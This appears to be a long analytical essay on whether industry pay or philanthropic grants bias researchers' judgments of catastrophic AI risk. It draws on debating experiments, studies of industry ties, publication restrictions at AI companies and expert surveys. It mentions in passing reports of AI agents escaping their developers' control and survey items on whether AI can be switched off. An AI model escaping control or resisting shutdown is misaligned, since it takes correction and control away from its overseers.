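Suppose one engineer studies the arguments for AI risk as a student, finds them weak, and then joins an AI company. Another reads the same arguments a year after joining, when she already holds shares, and also finds them weak. The timing experiments are a reason to give the first engineer's opinion more weight, because she formed it before she had a stake in the answer.

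Studying the case for AI risk before joining an AI company protects an engineer's judgment less than it seems to. A machine learning student knows which employers pay best long before she applies, so she may already have read the essays as a future employee. Her early opinion also covers only the evidence that existed then, and she reads later evidence, such as reports of AI agents that escaped their developers' control, as a shareholder. Comparing engineers who studied the case before joining with those who studied it afterward wouldn't measure the effect, because some who studied it first and found it strong will have stayed away from the company.

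A researcher who starts reading about AI risk only after a foundation hires her to study it is in the same position as the second engineer, but with the opposite interest. She knows that a finding of no danger would make her next grant harder to win. If a researcher worried about AI for years before anyone paid her to study it, the grant can't have caused the worry, although it may affect how she reads new evidence. This second case describes the field's pioneers better than it describes people who entered through paid fellowships.

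The debating result probably applies more to grant-funded essayists than to engineers. Essayists, lobbyists and chief executives spend their time persuading, as debaters do, while an engineer writes code and may go months without having to defend AI to anyone. Engineers are more like the advisers with commissions, who had a stake in a product. Schwardmann and colleagues also mention squatters who became more favourable to markets after receiving legal title to their land nearly at random. This is some of the best evidence that ownership alone can change opinions, because the stakes were large and lasting.

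### What changes outside the laboratory

The debating result allows a rough estimate of how many employees would change their minds. In the earlier example, 200 of the 500 employees accepted the risk case when they were hired. If strength of conviction follows a bell curve, and the job moves each employee as far as the lottery moved a debater, about an eighth of a standard deviation, the share who accept the risk case would fall from 40% to 35%. About 25 people would then change their minds, instead of 100. The same calculation with the laboratory average gives about 75. If employees wrote as rarely as they did in that example, losing 25 convinced colleagues would reduce the written record by less than one text.

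Real careers differ from the experiments in ways that could make these numbers too low or too high. The most obvious difference is that the experiments paid a few euros, while an AI company may pay millions. If larger rewards produce more bias, the experiments probably understate it, but the evidence for this is mixed. In 1959 Festinger and Carlsmith paid people to tell others that a boring task was enjoyable. Those who got $1 then rated the task 1.8 points more interesting, on a scale from -5 to 5, than people who got nothing. Those who got $20 rated it only 0.4 points more interesting. The usual explanation is that $20 was reason enough to tell the lie, while those who got $1 had to convince themselves that it was partly true. A very well-paid engineer might likewise tell herself that she is there for the money and keep her worries about AI. Larger gifts also had less effect in Malmendier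 and Schmidt's experiment, although it measured favours rather than beliefs.

An engineer loses almost nothing by being wrong about AI risk, because her opinion doesn't affect whether a catastrophe happens. Debaters in the experiments could lose a prize by being wrong, but raising the prize from 5 to 50 euros had no clear effect on their bias. This difference in stakes therefore probably matters little, and if anything it makes the experiments understate a job's effect on belief.

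Exposure in the experiments lasted only minutes, compared with years in a career. Years of defending a product among colleagues who share its rewards would presumably strengthen the effect, especially since the debaters' bias persisted overnight. But a career also gives people time to meet good counterarguments and to correct for their own interests. Schwardmann and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who put their own savings into poorly performing funds that paid them commissions, and on mortgage companies' sales staff who did badly with their own property before the 2008 crash. These people had long careers and lost money, which suggests that experience doesn't remove the bias. Still, they had chosen their jobs, and people who were optimistic about mortgages may have been more likely to sell them.

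Most of the participants were students, so the experiments may overstate the bias in experts. Experienced debaters partly resisted it on questions of fact. But experience didn't help at all when they judged which side had the stronger case, which is closer to the judgment experts make about AI risk.

The factual questions also had answers that the researchers could look up. AI risk has no such answer yet, and uncertain evidence is easier to interpret in a convenient way, so a career could bias people more than the experiments did. However, the debaters were often guessing about obscure statistics, and guesses are easy to change. Someone who has argued about AI for ten years has a firmer opinion, and spending fifteen minutes preparing to argue the other side would probably change it little.

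## Studies comparing industry-tied and independent research

The usual way to check whether jobs or grants change what researchers publish is to sort studies by who paid for them and compare their conclusions. The best-measured comparisons are in medicine. Cochrane, a network of researchers who combine the results of medical studies, published a review of industry sponsorship and study outcomes in 2017. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite it as evidence that studies funded by makers of drugs and medical devices routinely report greater effectiveness. Reviewers can make this comparison because many trials test nearly the same thing, whether a treatment works better than some alternative. The difference may not be entirely due to bias, since a company may pay for trials only of drugs it already expects to work.

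Papers about technology are much less alike, which may be why two recent studies of them counted ties, citations and topics instead of conclusions.

### Ties to industry in social media research

*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, by Joseph Bak-Coleman, Jevin West, Cailin O'Connor and Carl Bergstrom, covers ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft and X. Three of these companies are now among the biggest spenders on AI. The team searched Science, Nature, PNAS and four of their sister journals for articles that mention social media or a major platform in the title or abstract. They kept the articles that were linked by shared references, which left 295 articles by 1,210 authors.

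An author had a tie if one of the companies had employed or funded her, or if she had worked with its employees. The team found ties in OpenAlex, a free database of scholarly work, and in the companies' own announcements of grants and fellowships. They then checked every job and grant by hand against another source. A tie counted only if it fell within the journal's period for declaring competing interests, which is three years for Nature, four for PNAS and five for Science. Ties counted regardless of which platform the article was about, because a study of one company's product can also affect its rivals.

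| Where the team looked for a tie | Share of articles with one |
|---|---|
| Company employees among the authors | 8% |
| The statement of competing interests | 13% |
| Anywhere in the article | 20% |
| Public records about the authors | 49% |
| Public records about the authors and editors | 66% |
| The same, plus an estimate for anonymous reviewers | 80% |

In 227 of the articles, the authors stated that they had no competing interests. Public records showed a tie for 42% of those.

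The 49% is the share of articles with at least one industry-tied author, not the share of authors with ties, which was only 21%. If four people write an article and each has an independent 21% chance of a tie, the chance that at least one of them has a tie is 61%. So a minority of tied researchers, spread across many articles, is enough to produce the 49%. Most of the ties were past collaborations, some of which may have been on other subjects.

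However, public records miss a lot. When the team compared them with the editors' CVs, only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor appeared in the records. The records also leave out shares, consulting work and gifts with no conditions attached.

Company support was very concentrated, with the top 10% of authors having 79% of it. The team measured support by adding up each author's years of funding or collaboration with each company. The average total was 1.27 years and the highest was 33. Authors with three or more of these articles were likely to have a tie, and those with six or more almost always did. Industrial selection, in which companies fund people whose work already suits them, would produce this pattern, but so would companies wanting to work with the best-known people.

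Researchers with industry ties also edit and review other people's papers. About a third of the articles with an academic editor were handled by one with a recent tie, and none of the published articles disclosed the tie. For editors with ties, 11% of the articles they handled were by their own recent co-authors, while no editor without ties handled a recent co-author's article. The 80% in the table is less certain than the other figures because it is based on the assumption that anonymous reviewers had ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named (about 30%).

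Articles with industry ties received roughly twice as much attention as the others, counting citations, news stories, policy documents, social media posts and Wikipedia references. The researchers couldn't tell whether this came from the companies' publicity, better data or more famous authors.

The evidence about topics comes closest to showing that industry affects what the public learns. The team sorted the articles into five topics by their shared references. If companies had no preference among topics, about half of the articles in each should have had industry ties, as was roughly true of mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were unusually common in research on how people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on platform dynamics, the work most likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms themselves. Many of the misinformation studies are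 experiments on why people pass on false headlines, so they direct attention to users. The misinformation articles drew half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them.

The team says only that this is consistent with companies steering research away from their products. Companies might persuade scientists to change subjects, or they might support scientists who had already chosen subjects that suit the companies. Company support might also make scientists prominent, or companies might seek out scientists who are already prominent. The team compared only topics, so an industry-tied study of misinformation may well be more critical of the platforms than an independent one.

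Two of the four researchers disclosed small industry ties of their own. Google and Meta had paid for their accommodation at conferences, Amazon had paid them for a talk, and Microsoft has funded their university centre. The group also had philanthropic support from a Templeton charity and the Knight Foundation, which helped pay for its 2025 article on industry influence.

### Citations to AI papers with industry funding

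In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) studied about 49,800 AI papers from ten leading conferences. They classed a paper as industry-funded only if its authors thanked a company for funding in the acknowledgements. By this strict test, the industry-funded share rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. They suspect it fell because companies had begun to skip conferences and publish on their own websites.

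| Funding acknowledged, 2018–2022 | Papers | Median citations | Mean citations | Average age of the work they cite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 4,801 | 86 | 304 | 4.8 years |
| Public or nonprofit | 25,190 | 44 | 171 | 4.9 years |
| None | 19,820 | 10 | 49 | About 5 years |

The typical industry-funded paper therefore received nearly twice as many citations as one with public or nonprofit money. Gnewuch and Ruas report a larger gap in their summary, where 12% of industry-funded papers achieved high citation rates, compared with 4% and 2% for the other groups. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index by its number of papers. An h5-index of 570 means that 570 papers have at least 570 citations each. The medians are a fairer comparison because the index grows more slowly than the number of papers, so dividing one by the other favors small groups, and the industry-funded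 group is by far the smallest.

They also report a correlation of 0.133 between funding and citations, and say that funding accounts for 13.3% of the variation. A correlation of that size normally accounts for less than 2%.

The other two results in the paper's title are weaker still. "Insularity" means citing work with the same kind of funding. Industry-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than the average across the three groups would predict. The other two groups had an even stronger preference for papers with their own kind of funding, so the tendency is not peculiar to industry. The "recency bias" is a difference of about three months in the age of the papers cited.

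This study did not examine what the papers concluded about risk. An essay arguing that AI will probably kill everyone and one calling the idea absurd would count the same if both thanked Google and received the same number of citations. The study also groups philanthropists with government science agencies, so it provides no separate evidence about philanthropists. Gnewuch and Ruas mention an earlier study, closer to the subject, which found that 59% of papers on the ethics and social effects of AI in top journals had at least one author with financial ties to a large technology company. This figure also counts only ties, but it suggests that industry money reaches academics who write about AI's harms.

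### Unpublished findings at AI companies

A count of published papers misses those that a company never released. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe several ways a company can affect what the public learns without committing fraud, using examples mostly from social media, tobacco and oil. There are recent cases at AI companies too, although much of the evidence comes from unnamed employees who spoke to newspapers.

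The simplest way for a company to skew the research record is to withhold unwelcome findings. ExxonMobil made accurate forecasts of global warming in the late 1970s and kept them private. More recently, four Meta employees gave Congress documents to support their claim that the company hid research on the safety of children who use its virtual reality headsets. They said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect some of the evidence. Meta replied that any deletions of data were meant to protect minors' privacy.

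A similar dispute at OpenAI concerned economic research. Wired reported in December 2025 that the company had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative effects, citing four people close to the matter, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. At least two members of the economic research team left. One was Tom Cunningham, who now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm".

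OpenAI answered that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's scope to include AI's benefits and its effects on society. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, urged the company to act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. A wider scope doesn't rule out holding back bad news. OpenAI had faced similar complaints before. Miles Brundage, who led the team that studied how ready the world was for human-level AI, left in 2024, and Fortune (2024) noted that he wasn't the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research he wanted to publish.

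The economics dispute was about jobs, and the case for AI risk doesn't depend on job losses. But the dispute shows that a company whose chief executive had warned of extinction could be accused of holding back research on a much more ordinary harm. Ordinary harms may even be more sensitive for a company, because they are more immediate and voters already care about them.

### Which results a company publishes

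A company can also publish its favorable findings and withhold the rest. Facebook's researchers have published studies suggesting that the site helps people to grieve, to vote and to live longer. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that each of these findings may be true, but object that the collection gives a one-sided picture. They know of no Facebook paper on a failed attempt to reduce hate speech, although the company has presumably had several.

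The choice of statistical standard can have a similar effect. In a 2010 study of well-being, Meta's researchers accepted a lenient standard for calling a benefit real. Meta's later study of the 2020 election, done with academics, used a much stricter one. Leaving the platform was associated with a 2.6% drop in votes for Trump, which would have counted as a real effect under the lenient standard but didn't under the strict one. The strict standard is the better practice, and the studies are ten years apart, so changing norms might explain the difference as well as a wish to hide harm would.

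Google DeepMind has formal restrictions on publishing. According to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced a six-month embargo on some papers and that researchers needed several approvals before publishing. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, the company had held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Sada El-Balad's *DeepMind تؤجل نشر أبحاث الذكاء الاصطناعي لمنح جوجل ميزة تنافسية* adds that one of the blocked papers found Google's Gemini model to be less capable and less safe than OpenAI's GPT-4.

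According to ZDNet Korea's *제미나이 비판도 금지?"…딥마인드, 논문 발표 제한 논란*, DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers. It also said that its policy was to give companies affected by a security flaw a chance to fix it before publication, and that it had released some papers this way. This is normal practice in computer security, but it explains a delay, not a refusal to publish, and it doesn't apply to a comparison with Gemini.

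The rules seem designed to protect Google from competitors, and they could distort the evidence on AI risk in either direction. Readers who never learn that Gemini is less safe than a rival will think AI is safer than it is. If they judge progress by published papers, an embargo on new techniques will make them think AI is advancing more slowly than it is. But they will overestimate Gemini's abilities if they never see the results that showed it to be weaker. The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, complained in The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) that the restrictions would slow AI innovation, which people who fear the technology might see as a benefit.

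Google has since decided to move 90 specialists from DeepMind to Global Affairs, its lobbying and public policy division, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (2026). They test Google's models for dangers such as help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Several of them worried about losing their independence and their access to the people who build the models. Helen King, who leads the team, said that its work, access and staffing would stay the same and that the company would continue to support outside publication. Any effect would be hard to see from outside, because a lobbying division could influence which questions the team studies next without forbidding any papers. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, some British researchers at DeepMind have contracts that forbid them to criticise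 the company for life, although Google says it won't enforce this against people who leave.

### Support and access for outside researchers

Research by a company's own staff may look less trustworthy than independent work, so companies also support academics. OpenAI's Economist in Residence programme brings university economists onto its team part-time to lead their own work, and OpenAI says it supports independent inquiry. There is no evidence that it has steered their findings. The findings could still favour OpenAI if it happened to choose economists whose usual methods detect productivity gains better than job losses. An outsider could check this by comparing the chosen economists' earlier papers with those of similar economists OpenAI didn't choose.

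The 2025 article by Bak-Coleman and colleagues gives some idea of how often researchers leave such support unmentioned. Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received Meta grants or fellowships, but the team found only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledge the company's money. The comparison is rough, because some people may have published nothing from their grant and others several papers. The team guesses that most researchers who don't mention the money think it had no effect on them, rather than trying to hide it.

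Companies also control the data. X told some academics to delete what they had collected or pay $42,000 a month. Meta gave outside researchers a large dataset that was missing nearly half of the users whose politics were known, and several papers had used it before the gap was found. There is no sign that Meta did this on purpose. Independent researchers can observe what users do but not how the platform chooses what to show them, so they are left to study the users. Lack of access may therefore push even researchers without industry ties towards topics that suit the companies.

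The equivalent for AI risk is access to the most advanced models. Outsiders can use a public chatbot, but they can't see how the company trained it or test unreleased versions. In autumn 2026, OpenAI ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, assessed its safety systems from inside the company. METR said OpenAI redacted some of the findings METR could share, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. Anthropic promised METR access much like an employee's, but excluded categories of information it thought too likely to leak, such as the design of its models. OpenAI says it already works with outside safety organisations and will announce more collaborations.

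Commercial secrecy is a plausible motive for both limits, because a model's design is valuable to competitors. But the design may also affect how dangerous the model is. The same newspaper story describes OpenAI researchers who worried that new designs would make AI systems harder to understand and control. If they are right, the information that companies most want to protect is also some of what outside evaluators most need, whatever the companies' intentions.

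### How to compare conclusions about AI risk

Neither the study of social media articles nor the study of AI papers compares conclusions about catastrophic risk by funder, and that is the comparison the industry reply depends on. Researchers could make it in five steps:

1. Collect every paper and long essay from a fixed period, such as five years, that argues for or against the risk case or tests part of it, for example whether AI systems resist being switched off.
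2. Remove names, employers and acknowledgements, then have at least two people rate how dangerous each text says AI is. Where possible, they should also record its method.
3. Trace each author's ties to AI companies and to donors who fund work on AI risk, applying the same rule to both. Shares, computing credits and fellowships should count as well as grants.
4. Compare texts that address the same question in four groups: authors with industry ties, with donor ties, with both and with neither.
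5. Find authors who gained a tie during the period, and compare what they wrote before and after.

The before-and-after comparison only partly separates belief effects from selection effects, because an economist whose opinion changed after a company hired her may already have been changing her mind when she took the job.

Tracing ties fairly would be the hardest part. Some large donors publish lists of their grants, which is how Weiss-Blatt could add them up, but much company support never appears in public records. Suppose a researcher has 200 texts, half of them by authors with industry ties. Sixty of the tied texts and 40 of the independent ones dismiss the risk, so the true gap is 20 percentage points. Now suppose public records reveal the ties of only 14 of the 100 tied texts, the same detection rate as for editors' funding in the social media study. The researcher counts the other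 86 as independent, which raises the share of "independent" texts that dismiss the risk from 40% to 49%. The gap shrinks to 11 points, making industry money look about half as influential as it is.

A smaller gap also takes far more texts to detect. For an 80% chance of finding a gap at the usual level of statistical significance, a researcher needs roughly 95 texts in each group if the gap is 20 points and about 390 if it is 10 points. There may not be 390 sustained rebuttals of the risk case, let alone 390 by people with industry ties, so she might have to rely on shorter pieces or on experiments that test single steps of the argument.

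Even a clear result would be hard to interpret. If authors with industry ties were less worried about AI risk than authors with neither tie, and authors with donor ties were more worried, money or selection would probably contribute to both differences. But authors with neither tie wouldn't be a neutral standard, because people who write without pay do so partly out of conviction.

Rating published texts would also miss everything that companies hold back. Medicine partly addresses this problem with public registers, where researchers describe a trial before they run it so that others can notice if the results never appear. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that the law could require technology companies to disclose the nature of their experiments, if not the results. For AI companies, that would mean listing their safety tests, which would reveal abandoned experiments but not essays that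 employees considered writing and never started.

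## Surveys of AI researchers inside and outside industry

If pay and shares make people less worried about AI, researchers at companies should rate the danger lower than researchers at universities. Surveys can test this better than published papers because they also reach researchers who never write about the subject.

### Field's survey of 111 experts

The most direct comparison is *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025). "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Field ran the survey during a Cambridge fellowship for AI safety research, which also paid for it. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) answered. Most of the names came from papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and Field added doctoral students, some LinkedIn contacts and safety researchers from the fellowship itself. The paper came out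 in January 2025, so the answers predate this year's incidents with escaped AI agents.

Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "AGI" meant AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists.

| Statement (some shortened) | Industry | Academia | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
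| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 2.93 | 3.18 | 1.86 |
| We can always turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

Industry researchers agreed 0.30 points more strongly than academics that people overstate catastrophic risks, which is the direction we would expect if the industry reply were right. But Field counted only 18 people in industry and 73 in academia, and their answers varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.19. The standard error of the gap, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is 1.19 × √(1/18 + 1/73), or 0.31. The gap is therefore about one standard error, and samples of this size would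 differ by 0.30 or more about one time in three even if industry and academic researchers as a whole held identical views. The data are consistent with industry researchers being anywhere from 0.9 points more dismissive than academics to 0.3 points less dismissive.

Even those sample sizes are probably too high. Every industry average in the table is a whole number divided by 14 (3.57 is 50/14, for example), and the academic averages fit a sample of 55 in the same way. Many respondents seem to have dropped out before reaching these statements. With 14 and 55 people, the standard error rises to 0.36.

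The other statements show no consistent pattern either. Industry researchers sounded less worried than academics on the first three and more worried on the last three. In industry, 36% of researchers wanted more powerful systems as fast as possible, compared with 23% of academics, but the industry figure represents only five of 14 people.

Field would have needed about 250 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.30. A realistic gap may be smaller. The lottery changed debaters' beliefs by about an eighth of a standard deviation, and if a job changes beliefs only that much, Field would have needed about 1,000 people in each group.

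### Larger surveys

A team at University College London came closer to those numbers. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses to a survey emailed to nearly 100,000 people who had written AI papers, a response rate of 7.6%. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 23% in industry or government. They answered in June and July 2024, so these results are also dated.

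The team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 people who answered, 3.4% named existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the proportion naming existential risk was consistent between academia and industry. Karanam sorted most of the answers into categories by hand.

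This result is evidence against a large effect of industry pay, but it can't rule out a moderate one. If the people who answered this question matched the full sample, about 850 of them worked outside universities and research organisations, and 3.4% of 850 is 29 people. With so few, the true rate could be from about 2% to 5%. The question is also only a rough measure of belief. Someone who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone might still name deepfakes because she sees them every day, and someone who thinks the chance is 0.1% would probably name them too.

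The sectors did differ on another question from the same survey, with researchers at firms more often agreeing that the public is too anxious about AI's risks. A belief effect would produce this difference, which is probably the best survey evidence for the industry reply. However, the statement is about AI's risks in general, which for most people means fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A company researcher could think that the public worries too much about those and too little about extinction. Similar proportions in each sector agreed that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

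Researchers at firms were also more likely than those elsewhere to name hype (7% against 4%) or the effect on jobs (9% against 7%) as their main worry. The worry about hype fits poorly with the theory that a stake in AI makes people talk it up. It suggests that some insiders think their employers exaggerate what AI can do, and these people might write rebuttals of the risk case if someone paid them to.

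Researchers' worries about AI depended more on how powerful they thought it would become than on who employed them. Among those who thought human-level AI was inevitable, 5% named existential risk or the problem of controlling AI as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. The founders of the leading laboratories fit the same pattern.

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. Its latest round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 but used answers from December 2024. The details here come from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio. The team emailed 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. In one question, the team asked for the probability that future advances in AI would cause human extinction or a similarly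 severe and permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the average was 18%. When the team combined three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the probability at 10% or more.

These figures don't separate industry from academia. AI Impacts also thinks the survey probably under-represented researchers at the leading AI companies, who matter most to the comparison, because those companies publish less and less at the venues from which it took its names. Engineers who never publish aren't invited, so limits on publishing such as DeepMind's embargo affect surveys as well as the published record.

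The wording of a question can also affect answers more than an employer plausibly could. In the same survey, respondents on average put an even chance on machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. Bad wording affects industry and academic respondents alike, so it may not distort comparisons within one survey much. But comparing industry answers from one survey with academic answers from another is unreliable.

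The funding of these surveys raises the same suspicion as the funding of the essays. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, on an earlier round, reports that AI Impacts had taken money from Effective Altruism Funds and other donors who had supported campaigns on existential risk. Some researchers suggested that this had influenced how it framed its questions. O'Donovan and colleagues also object to the framing, because asking for a probability of extinction leaves no room for researchers to describe the danger in their own words. Their open question avoids that problem but tends to hide moderate worries about catastrophe behind everyday ones, so the 51% and the 3% can both be accurate.

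Two other well-known surveys treat experts mainly as a single group. In one, published in 2025, the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed 1,013 AI experts. It found that 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults. The experts' salaries are not the only possible explanation for this gap, since university experts also know more about AI than the public does, and people who expected AI to do harm had a reason to choose another field.

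The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and elsewhere (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the institute asked the panel about AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*). Even if half of the 339 worked in industry, the panel could reliably detect a gap between industry and other members only if it were at least about 0.3 standard deviations, more than twice what the debating experiments suggest. According to Portfolio, the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

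A newer survey is too small to settle the question. Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026, according to Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 30% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% thought it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes what is probably the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop that development. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts' respondents preferred a slower pace and another 34% a faster one. Opinion may have changed since then, but the two surveys asked different people different questions.

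All these surveys depend on the small minority who reply, and people who answer an email about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, as people who go to an evening event on extinction are. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that before one such event at Harvard, the audience gave an average probability of 50% for an AI catastrophe. AI researchers had averaged 16% on a nearly identical question in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the opposite concern, that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field's potential.

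### Why a gap would not show influence

Even if a perfect survey found company researchers much less worried than academics, the gap could arise because people choose employers partly by what they already believe. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 524 machine-learning researchers in 2019, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to if their employer decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons. Some might not follow through, but their skills were in high demand and they could easily find other work. In interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research published this autumn, one laboratory researcher said he would leave if he didn't think his work reduced the risk, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

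An invented example shows how large a gap sorting could create. Of 1,000 new machine learning graduates, 500 are worried about catastrophe. Companies hire 100 of the worried and 200 of the unworried, because many worried graduates don't apply. Without anyone changing their mind, one-third of the graduates at companies are then worried, compared with 57% of the rest, a gap of 24 percentage points.

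Sorting can also hide a real effect of industry jobs on beliefs. Suppose laboratories whose founders talk about the danger of AI attract 180 worried graduates and 120 unworried ones. Working there then convinces 43 of the worried graduates that there is little to fear, which leaves 46% of the laboratories' researchers worried. If 46% of the graduates who went elsewhere are also worried, a survey would find no gap, even though the job changed the minds of nearly a quarter of the worried people who took it. Karanam's finding that industry and academia were equally concerned therefore doesn't show that industry jobs leave beliefs unchanged.

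Sorting works in the other direction among safety researchers. The gap of 1.70 points between them and academics in Field's survey is over three standard errors, so it almost certainly isn't due to chance. But most people take up safety research because they are worried, and Field recruited most of these respondents through a safety research fellowship. The gap therefore doesn't prove that philanthropic grants create alarm, just as a low score among engineers wouldn't prove that industry jobs reduce it.

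"Industry" is also too broad a category, because it includes both a researcher at OpenAI with $1.5 million a year in shares and someone who builds fraud detection for a bank. A 2023 expert survey by the research centre GovAI singled out "AGI labs", meaning mainly companies that aim to build human-level AI, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. GovAI's *New Survey* also counts Microsoft and Meta among them, because they do similar research. Suppose that 10 of 100 industry respondents work at such laboratories and six of them are worried, while 27 of the other 90 are. The industry average would be 33%, so industry would appear less worried than academia if the academic figure were 40%, even though 60% of the laboratory staff, who have the most money at stake, were worried.

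If money changes beliefs, people with larger stakes should on average change theirs more. A better survey would therefore ask about shares, salary and grants as well as employer. It would also question the same people repeatedly, so that their answers could be compared before and after, as authors' texts can be. This is feasible, since some of the 524 people in Zhang and colleagues' survey had answered an earlier one in 2016. But few people change sector each year, so researchers would need to follow thousands of people to learn much.

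### Concern and familiarity with the arguments

Field suggests that many sceptics have never encountered the arguments for AI risk, an explanation that does not depend on money. The survey asked how well respondents knew four terms from safety research. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. This idea is central to the case for AI risk, but 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23). Among those who knew "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

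Evidence from the public is similar. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), American adults who knew more about current AI recognised the risks more readily and were more likely to support strong regulation. However, the institute campaigns for such regulation, and the same pattern could arise if worried people read more about AI.

The correlation in Field's survey is weak, and the safety researchers may account for most of it. They know the terms because they use them at work, and they were worried enough to choose that work. Seven of them seem to have answered the statement on overstated risks. If their familiarity was one and a half standard deviations above everyone else's, which is a guess, those seven alone would produce a correlation of about −0.17.

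Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped show whether reading about AI risk changes people's views or whether people who are already worried choose to read about it. Respondents read a randomly assigned passage and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages warned about AI or other new technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary magazine article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction. None of the warnings had a statistically significant effect. This is only weak evidence against the idea that sceptics just need to hear the case, because only 87 people completed this part, about 22 for each passage, and a few minutes' reading is a poor substitute for knowing the literature.

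The test of familiarity was also one-sided. All four terms come from the field that takes the danger seriously, much of it funded by philanthropists, and the survey had no matching list of well-known objections. Field also asked about technical machine learning, and one result there went the other way. People who knew more about Markov random fields, a statistical method, were more likely to think AGI too distant to worry about (a correlation of 0.28). A sceptic could take this as evidence that technical knowledge reduces alarm. O'Donovan and colleagues mention another pattern, from the sociology of technology, in which the people closest to a technology are less certain about it than those one step away.

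Familiarity with the arguments can explain a difference between industry and academia only if one group knows them better, and in Field's survey neither group had heard much of them. Money could still influence researchers' views by making them less likely to learn the arguments. An engineer with valuable shares has little reason to spend a weekend reading about why her work might be dangerous, so her pay may partly explain why she doesn't know them.

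### The Movchan survey on silence

Surveys of belief can't show whether people say what they think at work. In October 2026, Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, published a survey that seemed to show this. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, reports that 82% of the AI workers surveyed had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky, and 54% had done so more than once. Of those who stayed silent, 42% said they feared industry blacklisting and 40% feared losing equity. If the percentages are right, about a third of all respondents kept quiet partly because they feared losing equity.

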